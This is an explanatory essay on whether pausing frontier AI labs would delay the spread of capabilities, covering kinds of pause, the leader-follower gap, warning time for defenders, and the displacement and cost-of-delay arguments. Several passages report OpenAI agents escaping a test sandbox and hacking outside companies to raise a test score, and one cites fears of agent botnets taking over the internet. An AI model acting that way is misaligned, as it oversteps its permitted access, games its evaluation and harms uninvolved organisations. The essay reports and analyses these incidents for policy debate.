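# Would a pause at the leading AI labs slow the spread of AI capabilities?

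## What a pause stops, and what spreads

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models. Since 2023, a growing number of people, now including the heads of some of these companies, have wanted them to stop or slow down for a while so that society has time to prepare. The usual reply is that this wouldn't help much, because other developers soon reproduce every advance and some release the results for free.

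Suppose the leading labs stopped today. Whether the reply is right depends on when a model as good as today's best would be free for anyone to download, and when a better model would exist anywhere. The first date doesn't settle the second, though people often argue as though it did. A free equivalent of today's best model could appear within a year, while a better one could take much longer to build.

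The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached by a given date. The leaders are the companies at the frontier, and the followers are the developers who reach the same level later. Replication means that a follower reaches that level, by any method.

### How a frontier model comes about

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous dataset. This stage gives the model its basic abilities and is the slowest and most expensive, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and a checker scores the attempts. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring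 attempts more likely.

AI companies often have a finished model for some time before they release it to outsiders. According to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Anthropic's staff had a version of its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, and outsiders got it on 7 April.

Most leading labs sell access to their models over the internet. They keep the weights, the model's trained parameters, on their own machines, and can refuse a request or cut a customer off. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can take back once they are released. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model up to then.

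A company that wants to pause can delay pretraining, stop its reinforcement learning, withhold a finished model from customers, or restrict how its own staff use it. It can't control weights that other people already have, or training runs in other people's data centres. Most proposals also don't restrict the models already on sale. Rodriguez (2026) explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that governments could block all models stronger than today's tomorrow and people would go on using ChatGPT as they do now.

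### Four things people call a pause

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it was slowing down. WPXI ran an Associated Press story under the headline *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, while Sambad English's headline was *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Both were correct, because Anthropic had put off a training run and had also kept some advanced models from general release. It was also trying out a waiting period before new models could help build their successors. All three measures are called pauses, as is a cap on computing power, but they do quite different things.

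A halt to training is a pause in the strict sense, in which named developers do not train models above their current level for some period. The period can be fixed or depend on a condition. Rodriguez compares the conditional version to a building site where nobody tells the builders to work at half speed, but they stop adding floors if an engineer finds a crack in the foundations, and resume once it is fixed. An AI company would stop training if a model had a dangerous capability, such as great skill at hacking, and the company couldn't show it had the model under control. In practice a halt is rarely total. UA.News reports, from the notes to the announcement, that Anthropic moved one pretraining run from November to January and continued smaller experiments, which will recover part of the lost time. A halt is also hard to check. In a hostile blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches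 complains that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original November date.

A limit on inputs restricts what goes into a model, usually compute, the computing power that developers use to run experiments and to train and serve models. In the version Rodriguez describes, governments would cap the compute for any single model and raise the cap slowly. Compute is an attractive target because it depends on chips, physical objects that a state can monitor and refuse to export. The weakness of this approach is that algorithms improve, so developers can get more capability from the same compute every year. Rodriguez gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones, reportedly using a fraction of their compute.

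The rule's effect depends heavily on which input it counts. scaling01 puts OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model of early 2023, at 1.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to exceed that size. So a cap on parameters at GPT-4's level would have let through every open-weight model for more than three years, including DeepSeek's. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety, though he has proposed no values for the thresholds.

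In a release delay, the developer withholds a finished model from the public while development continues. Some commentators think pacing AI should mean only this. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues by analogy with medicines, where laboratories keep inventing compounds, some of them dangerous, and the barrier is between the laboratory and the pharmacy. Anthropic did something like a release delay with Mythos, which it held back from February to June 2026. A release delay hides the frontier from the public but doesn't stop it from advancing.

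The newest of the four is a waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research. The worry behind it is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. During the waiting period, the company may study the model but may not use it to make later models more capable. Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days, and Amodei wants a law that starts at 60 to 90 days. Both exempt safety work. Such a rule slows the leaders without stopping them, which is now called pacing. The biggest question in the pacing debate is now whether to curb the use of AI in designing better AI, according to the introduction to the Institute for Progress's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*.

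### Who does the copying

Diffusion is the spread of the ability to build or run models of a given capability, and it happens in two ways. In one, a well-funded rival trains its own model with its own chips and staff. Other American companies can do this, as can Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

A small group, such as a university department or a criminal gang, cannot pay for pretraining anywhere near the frontier. It can wait until somebody publishes suitable weights and then adapt them, but even that takes equipment. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any single AI chip holds, so the group has to buy or rent a cluster of chips. When a small group gets a given capability therefore depends mostly on what a few rich followers decide to release. If those followers all kept their weights private, a capability could reach half a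 dozen companies and spread no further for a good while.

A pause on training would not stop adoption, the use of AI across the economy, because hospitals, law firms and factories could keep finding uses for models that already exist. Much of this adoption is still to come, and Rodriguez thinks people have barely begun to use what today's models can do. AI would certainly keep spreading in this sense during a pause, but we can't infer from that when the next level of capability would arrive.

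### The gap, looking back and looking forward

The gap is the number of months between a leader and a follower reaching the same level. It has two versions, which scaling01 separates. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leaders were where the followers are now. The forward-looking gap is the time the followers will need to reach today's frontier.

Suppose both sides improve at constant rates. If the leaders are *D* points ahead on some capability score and gain *a* points a year while the followers gain *b*, the backward-looking gap is *D/a* years and the forward-looking gap is *D/b* years. The two gaps are equal only when both sides improve at the same rate. To take invented numbers, if the leaders are 6 points ahead and gain 15 a year, they passed the followers' present level 4.8 months ago. If the followers gain 10 a year, they will reach the leaders' present level in 7.2 months.

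The first of the two opening questions is about the forward-looking gap, which nobody can measure today. An analyst can calculate the backward-looking gap from the scores and release dates of existing models, but estimating the forward-looking gap requires guessing how many chips and researchers the followers will have and how much AI itself will speed up their work. Once a follower catches up to today's frontier, the time it took can be measured, and it will equal the backward-looking gap on that day. Analysts already have this measurement for past frontiers.

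China's estimated lag behind the United States depends heavily on whether the estimate looks back or forward. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Using the ECI, scaling01 estimated after Kimi K3 that China was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind looking back, but that it would match Mythos Preview about 8.6 to 11 months after that model's release. The forward estimate extends a trend from years when the leaders kept advancing and the followers could watch them, which would no longer be true in a pause.

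Even the backward-looking gap is hard to measure precisely. It depends on the test used. Kimi K3 was comparable to the American frontier in programming, but on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it trailed an OpenAI model that was seven months old. Models also improve in jumps, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leaders' models, and the analyst must pick one of them or fit a trend line. Finally, the gap is measured from release dates, so a leader that holds back a finished model looks closer to its followers than it is, which scaling01 suspects happened in the summer of 2026.

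Neither version of the gap covers the second opening question, about the next level. A gap describes how followers reach a level that another lab got to first. Once a follower catches up with leaders that have paused, past gaps don't show how fast it would advance without a lab ahead of it.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The proposal became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, the founder of the Mila research institute. Mila announced Bengio's signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The request was narrow, and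 the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the organisers did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market.

The labs did not pause in the six months after the pause letter, according to MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023). Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate, set up by a member of the Center for Effective Altruism, among people who all thought AI dangerous. None of them would defend a simple six-month pause. Most expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for the next big training run anyway, so the pause might have stopped nothing. Some preferred a pause that lasts until a regulator is in place, and others wanted a total stop. A third group wanted what the blog calls a surgical pause, in which the leading labs continue until just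 before AI becomes dangerous, then pause and use their whole lead to work on safety.

The calls of 2026 came largely from inside the companies, and most avoided the word "pause". In June, however, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, urged the major labs to consider a coordinated pause, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter asks for the ability to slow down later rather than a slowdown now, and thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this distinction one of its best moves.

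On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to coordinate on speed, and governments to seek a global arrangement. He dismissed the 2023 proposal as premature because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much about safety from them. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported the same day that Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with him. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law to govern the pace of frontier AI, but still called an outright stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI reports that the law would bind frontier companies but not smaller ones. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter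 than humans a superintelligence may become.

People also used to expect copying to take years. Astral Codex Ten explained the surgical pause with a hypothetical example in which China was two years behind the West, so the West could pause for just under two years. WPXI reports that in November 2026 Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On his numbers, a surgical pause that kept America ahead of China could rarely last as long as a year.

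## The case that a pause gives society time

People who want the leading labs to slow down mostly accept that other developers will copy them. Their argument doesn't need the copying to stop, only to come later than it otherwise would. It has four premises:

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first at a few companies.
2. Other developers reach the same capabilities later.
3. If the first company gets there later, so do the others.
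4. People can use the extra months to make the capability less harmful.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two, and most of the argument is over the third. The fourth gets less scrutiny than it should, because it's easy to agree that more time would be useful without saying how anyone would use it.

In July, Altman told a podcast that developers may have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes a June statement from Anthropic that gives another use for the time, which is that alignment research has to keep up too. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, including when nobody is checking. Unlike hardening, which helps when a capability spreads,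 alignment research helps even if one company keeps the model to itself.

### How much delay, and for whom

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, he thinks AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because AI systems now do more of the work of building their successors. Second, OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of more skilled agents with the same defects could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

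Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take the time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. He also wants the public to have that time to deliberate about how society uses AI.

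*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by employees at frontier AI labs, states that society may need a way to "buy time" to deal with new dangers, improve security and tighten oversight. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Support varied by lab. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on the names on the website and staff numbers on LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

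The Institute for Progress restates the letter as an argument of its own: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and having the option to slow down is a good way to address those risks. That argument doesn't mention followers, who come in through the letter's complaint that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon. If everyone shared his views, he wrote, there would be a worldwide pause on making AI more capable, building more hardware for it and doing the relevant research into algorithms. He didn't expect that to happen, so he considered a much weaker rule, a US law forbidding training runs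 that used more compute than the best existing models until someone had a convincing way to bound the risks. He assumed no progress yet on enforcing it abroad, fairly weak enforcement at home, and continued improvement in chips and algorithms. He thought even this would probably be good, because it would signal to the rest of the world how serious the threat was, but he had very low confidence in that judgment. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and there was a good chance that the next administration would cancel it. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

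The surgical pause, in which a leader uses its lead to work on safety just before AI becomes dangerous, requires the least cooperation from others. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that a single leading lab could in theory do this without any agreement, though an agreement could give it more time. But the lab has to know how close it is to dangerous AI and how big its lead is, and it may know neither. Alexander mentions that OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind promised to do something like this when the time was right, "with varying levels of believability". Mowshowitz doesn't expect that anyone will often be willing to use up a whole lead.

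Some people doubt that the companies mean it. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* adds that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company that would keep taking in billions in revenue. These doubts don't make the premises false, but they matter for the fourth one, because if a company decides for itself when it has used the time well enough, outsiders have to take its word.

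### The answer to copying

Amodei's answer starts from his estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and lead Chinese models by 6 to 12 months. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report on his November essay, puts the lead over China at 6 to 12 months at best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's conclusion that the lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to restrain China.

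The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists Amodei's other proposals: restrictions on sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission. He does not target open-weight models as such, and Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it has never advocated banning them. Under his plan, copies would therefore still appear and anyone could still download them, but later.

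The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that Amodei asks America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two demands are compatible, since the lead also depends on how fast China moves. But in Amodei's argument, the third premise is only partly an observation about how AI spreads, because it also depends on export controls and security to make it true.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but American labs lead Chinese ones by at most a year. If, for illustration, American labs were due to reach some critical level of capability in month 12 and Chinese labs in month 21, a one-year delay would put the Americans three months behind, unless the Chinese were also delayed by at least three months. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei acknowledges that this limits how much democracies can slow down on their own, and his plan ends with an attempt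 to coordinate with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful about acting without China's agreement, on the ground that Chinese labs get much of their speed from following American ones.

A pause by one company is weaker still. If the labs are a few months apart and one stops for longer than that, another just reaches the same capabilities first. While Anthropic was putting off its next training run, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). So the argument needs all the leading labs to slow down, through a law like Karnofsky's or through the coordination that the employees want. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, thinks America and China would be enough to start with. When Anthropic proposed a global mechanism in June, it said a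 pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and had a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

Amodei also thinks some copying is good. His second essay describes a "race to the top", in which one company publishes a safety method and others adopt it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few recruits have mentioned it. He admits that being in front makes this work better but also accelerates the field. In a footnote, he adds that it works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz takes that as a reason to doubt that Anthropic has to race.

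### The gap as warning time

The gap between a leading lab and its followers is useful even without a pause. Once a closed model shows a dangerous capability, defenders know that it is possible and roughly what it looks like. They have until an open-weight model matches it to prepare, because nobody can switch off an open-weight model or refuse its users' requests. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer.

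In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues describe what people could do with the extra time. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. If anyone could download a model capable of breaking into computers, people could still avoid some attacks by making misuse harder, defend against others by fixing vulnerable software, and limit the damage from the rest by keeping working backups. This kind of adaptation doesn't depend on keeping the model scarce forever, which is why it appeals to people who think copying is inevitable.

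However, a pause can also shorten the buffer. In the earlier invented example, the leaders reach a dangerous capability in month 12 and a free equivalent appears in month 21. Suppose the leaders pause for six months.

| How much of the delay reaches the followers | Leaders get there | Free equivalent appears | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | month 12 | month 21 | 9 months |
| All of it | month 18 | month 27 | 9 months |
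| Half of it | month 18 | month 24 | 6 months |
| None of it | month 18 | month 21 | 3 months |

If a six-month pause at the leading labs also delays the followers by six months, society gains six months, and defenders still have nine months to work with a closed model before a free one comes out. If the followers aren't delayed, the free model comes out on the same day as it would have without the pause, and defenders have only three months with the closed model. In that case, if the leaders paused for a year, the first model with the capability would be one that anybody could download.

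A pause helps with some kinds of preparation more than others. A government can set up an inspectorate, hire security staff or replace old hospital computers before a dangerous model exists. The deadline for that work is the release of a free model with the same capabilities, so any delay to that release helps. But the best tool for finding the flaws that a new model can exploit is the model itself. Defenders looking for those flaws would rather a leading lab built the model, kept it from the public and lent it to them.

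### Mythos and the defenders' head start

Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview in 2026. Defenders were the first outsiders to get the model, on 7 April, about two months before ordinary customers. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that holding it back until June probably reduced the company's lead.

Defenders have a longer head start over anyone who needs the model's weights. Anthropic can refuse to help with an attack, so a serious attacker would prefer a model running on machines they control. scaling01 forecasts that China will match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April release. If the first Chinese lab to do so publishes its weights, attackers could run a comparable model themselves sometime between late December 2026 and early March 2027.

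The window for cyber defence may have been shorter than that. The forecast is based on the general Epoch Capabilities Index, but Kimi K3 had caught up further in programming than in mathematics, and finding software flaws is much more like programming. A defender who planned around the general index could be some months late.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a rich company can do a great deal of security repair in well under a year. Profile reports, from Amodei's November essay, that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own internal systems. It had moved dozens of specialists to security work over the previous months, was moving more than 100 others, and was replacing services from outside suppliers with software it could write itself. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how serious the problems were or how many remain. A small hospital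 or a water company can't reassign a hundred specialists. It mostly has to wait for its suppliers to fix their products, and it isn't protected until someone installs the fixes.

The July incident shows a bigger problem with the buffer, which protects society from people who don't yet have a capability but not from a leader that loses control of its own model. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems from inside a test, without any criminal needing an open-weight equivalent. The warning time also ends at once if a thief copies the weights. Defenders gain nothing against either danger when a leader builds a model early and keeps it private, but training it later does help. That makes it hard to name one best kind of delay, even for cybersecurity alone.

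### Whether safety researchers need stronger models

In the 2023 debate that Alexander describes, Nora Belrose objected that a pause on stronger models would also pause work on the things safety researchers would most like to study. She thought the theorising done before there were interesting AI systems to experiment on was wrong and had left the field with dead-end ideas that still confused it. Her example was Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had even described something like the direction that alignment research later took. Alexander concludes that Bostrom made some useful theoretical points but that most of his practical speculations now look outdated, which seems to concede a fair part of Belrose's case.

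The usual reply is about timing. If researchers learn more from stronger models, the pause should come late, just before the dangerous ones. Amodei believes that point has arrived. Studying the alignment of the models of 2023, he writes, was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria, whereas today's models are an "almost endless gold mine". Karnofsky thought in 2023 that researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models they had. So two people who both want to buy time disagree by about three years on when the time became worth buying. I'd expect similar disagreement at every later date, because the next model will always have something to teach, and a lab that wants to carry on can always say so. (Amodei, to be fair, is arguing against his own company's short-term interest when he says that the present models will do.)

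Researchers could use a pause to work on problems that already exist in current models. For example, a Google DeepMind researcher who signed the employees' letter as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI system behaves well, but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. The tools for this work have also improved. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think that slowing down was pointless, and that a year's pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers, and now thinks that six more months might decide how things go. The same agents also speed up the people who make models more capable, so the extra months are worth more only if the pause holds those people back.

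Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, doubts the fourth premise. He supports slowing down and thinks the letter is decent by the standards of 2024. But he considers human security measures futile once recursive self-improvement is well under way, and he asks how oversight would solve the problem. If he is right, a year spent improving security and adding inspectors gains another year of normal life and little else. Amodei's year or two is valuable only if careful people can make real progress on alignment in that time, which nobody has shown.

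### What a month of delay costs

Amodei explains the harm of delay through the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. If he is right, each month of delay would harm people who could have been cured sooner.

About 60 million people die each year, or 5 million a month. If AI would eventually prevent a fifth of those deaths, and a one-month pause would delay every cure by a month, then roughly a million people would die because of the pause. Counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 1 in 8,000. People who put that chance at 10% or more will readily believe that a pause could lower it by that much, while those who think it negligible will expect a million deaths with no benefit.

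A month's pause on training would probably delay new cures by less than a month, because existing models would stay in use and much of the time it takes to develop a drug goes to laboratory work and clinical trials. Mowshowitz also expects that adoption and sales would rise if the labs moved some effort from capability to safety.

Alexander compares the risk from AI with other dangers. He puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. Without AI, he thinks it is more likely than not that within 100 years people will either be dead, most likely from engineered diseases, or be well into social collapse. A 50% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.7% a year, so a one-year pause would break even if it lowered the AI risk from 20% to roughly 19.3%. An even smaller reduction would be enough, because he expects the other dangers to take generations to reach crisis level. So he can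 favour short, carefully tailored pauses while fearing a permanent ban.

Measuring the downside of a pause by the month assumes that the pause ends. In the same debate, Matthew Barnett pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests, and to nuclear regulation so strict that hardly anyone built a plant for decades. Most participants thought a pause on AI would have to be temporary, because training keeps getting cheaper and governments wouldn't be willing to enforce it. This only partly reassures Alexander, who writes that people a century ago would have been just as sure that California could never effectively ban building houses.

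## The case that copying defeats a pause

People who say that copying defeats a pause can mean different things. Some mean that other developers will reach the same capabilities anyway, so nobody gains time (futility). Some mean that the lead will pass to developers who are less careful, more secretive or under another government (displacement). Smaller companies often mean that a pause would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from rivals who are catching up (concentration). Politicians and executives tend to conflate these arguments, but futility and displacement apply if other developers keep working during a pause, while concentration applies if they have to stop too.

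### Followers get there anyway

ChinaTalk describes a common intuition that if America slowed down, China would continue at about the same rate until it took the lead. People assume this more often than they argue for it. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the site where developers publish and download open models, has offered a reason China might catch up, though he was discussing competition with China, not a pause. According to am730's *Hugging Face CEO：中國在AI競賽領先 開放模型領域佔主導*, a Hong Kong newspaper report, he told CNBC in August 2026 that Chinese companies might start catching up with American ones at the frontier as early as 2027. He said this was because Chinese companies collaborate and share their models, while American developers are "building in silos".

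If he is right, Chinese labs learn a lot from each other, and a pause at OpenAI wouldn't take that away from them. Futility depends on something like this, because it assumes that followers can do without the leaders' new work. But a lab can learn from its neighbours and from American models at the same time, so the sharing that Delangue describes doesn't show that Chinese labs could manage on the first alone. (His business also depends on people sharing models.)

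The small gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle the question either. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of Chinese commentary, cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index for a performance gap of 2.7% between the two countries' best models. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast the scores rise. The gap could also be equally small whether Chinese labs were working independently or following closely, but only close followers would slow down when the leaders did.

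The argument that copying defeats a pause is most convincing for capabilities that already exist. Trailing labs can study models already on sale, and a pause wouldn't take those away. They couldn't study more capable models until somebody built them.

Even if followers don't slow down, a pause can change how many companies have a dangerous capability at a given time. Suppose four American labs would reach one in month 12, and a Chinese lab will reach it in month 21 whatever the Americans do. If the Americans pause for nine months, all five get there in month 21, and nobody has the capability during the nine months when four companies would have had it. If each of the four had a 2% chance per year of losing control of its model (an invented figure), the pause would avoid a total risk of about 6%. This matters little to someone who worries only about criminals downloading a free model, since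 that model would come out at the same time either way. It matters more since July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test.

The second company to reach a capability may matter less than the first to release it openly, because a government can inspect, sue or negotiate with five companies but not with everyone who has downloaded a model. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports on a July 2026 statement in favour of open-weight models by more than two dozen technology companies and industry groups. They acknowledged that modified versions of a released model are hard to trace or reverse.

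The signatories answered that defenders need models about as capable as the attackers'. Delangue gave the example of his company, Hugging Face, which used Chinese open models to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Copying can therefore help the people a pause is supposed to protect, although Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most companies that will have to defend themselves.

Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, takes a more cynical view, unrelated to copying. Sputnik quotes him as saying that no company will really slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Anthropic's six-week postponement two months later is weak evidence against him.

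### Someone worse takes the lead

American officials mostly talk about displacement. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins, and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder: he wanted labs to answer for what they create, but thought it important to stay ahead of China.

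David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. He added that they also had a selfish reason to slow down, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack. His advice makes more sense if he expects other American companies to take the lead than if he thinks any American slowdown would hand it to China.

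Nora Belrose gave a much more detailed account of displacement in the 2023 debate. She distinguished the pause its supporters would ideally impose from the one real governments would agree to. She expected the real one to leave out major countries, since each would have economic and military reasons to refuse, or to sign and carry on in secret. Some developers in the pausing countries would then rent computers abroad and continue illegally. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign labs, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the pause would spend more on AI to get ahead while they had the chance. On her account, a pause would improve the position of foreign labs and also leave more of the work to people who are less careful about safety.

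She also expected companies to exploit the definition of a frontier model, for example by using fewer parameters more efficiently. That was a good guess, since many strong models would have passed under a parameter cap set at GPT-4's level. She thought that as other countries caught up, political pressure would force the pausing countries to end the pause quickly. She considered this dangerous because better chips would have accumulated in the meantime.

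But Belrose assumed that AI outside the pausing countries would keep improving at a steady but somewhat slower pace. She didn't say how much slower, and her argument gets weaker the larger the slowdown is.

Followers can overtake the leaders only if the pause lasts longer than they need to catch up. In the earlier invented example, where the leaders are 6 points ahead, followers who kept their speed would catch up 7.2 months into a pause. A six-week pause would shrink the lead by a little over one point. A six-month pause would leave the leaders one point ahead, which is less than a month of progress at their usual speed.

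A pause can do harm even if nobody overtakes the leader. A lab only three weeks ahead has no time for a surgical pause, so if one country pauses early, it could use up the lead it would need to pause later. This seems a stronger objection than the claim that China would win, because it also applies to short pauses.

One way to test the worry is to imagine that China paused and America didn't. American labs might use the extra time to be more careful, or they might go just as fast and gain a commanding lead. If we expect them to relax a little, we should expect some of the same from Chinese labs if America paused. Expecting American labs to race on is a reason to fear a pause at home, but it also implies that a bigger American lead wouldn't make American labs safer.

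### How bad a lost lead would be

The displacement argument also depends on the new leader being worse. Anthropic has argued something close to this. In a May 2026 paper, it described two futures, one in which America has a commanding lead and another in which China keeps up and authoritarian governments come to lead in AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacked the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He also quotes a 2025 essay in which Amodei argued that even with equally good models, China could put more talent, capital and focus into military uses.

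Ding replies that having a capability is very different from using it across an economy or an army. In his research on technologies such as electricity, adoption took decades, and armies gained more from better communications, transport and logistics than from spectacular weapons. He also doubts that China adopts technology faster. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing. If Ding is right, a few months in second place would do America little harm.

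Ding's argument is a good one about hospitals and armies, but it's weaker against the fear of recursive self-improvement, because a lab that uses its model to build the next one doesn't have to wait for the rest of the economy. A reader of Ding's post similarly complained that he hardly takes this possibility seriously. Ding does give one example from inside a lab, where three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. But three people changing how they work is a small obstacle compared with rewiring a country's factories.

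He also isn't convinced that a large American lead is safer. He cites a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues of teams racing to build AI. In the model, when each team knows only about its own progress, adding competitors makes things worse at low levels of capability but better at higher ones. This supports his view only indirectly, because the result is about the number of teams and the debate is about how far ahead one of them is. But it counts against assuming that a close race is always the worst case.

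### What safety rules cost the lead

Scott Alexander used numerical estimates to respond to the China argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in November 2025. He started with an estimate that America had ten times as much computing power as China, and took this to mean a lead of one to two years. He then asked how much the safety bills of the time would shorten that lead. Those bills, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, mainly required the biggest companies to publish safety policies, test their models for dangerous capabilities and report what they found.

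He estimates that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that already do such tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train OpenAI's GPT-6, so the tests would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He added another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With that combined 2% cost, America could train a model 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of 10 times.

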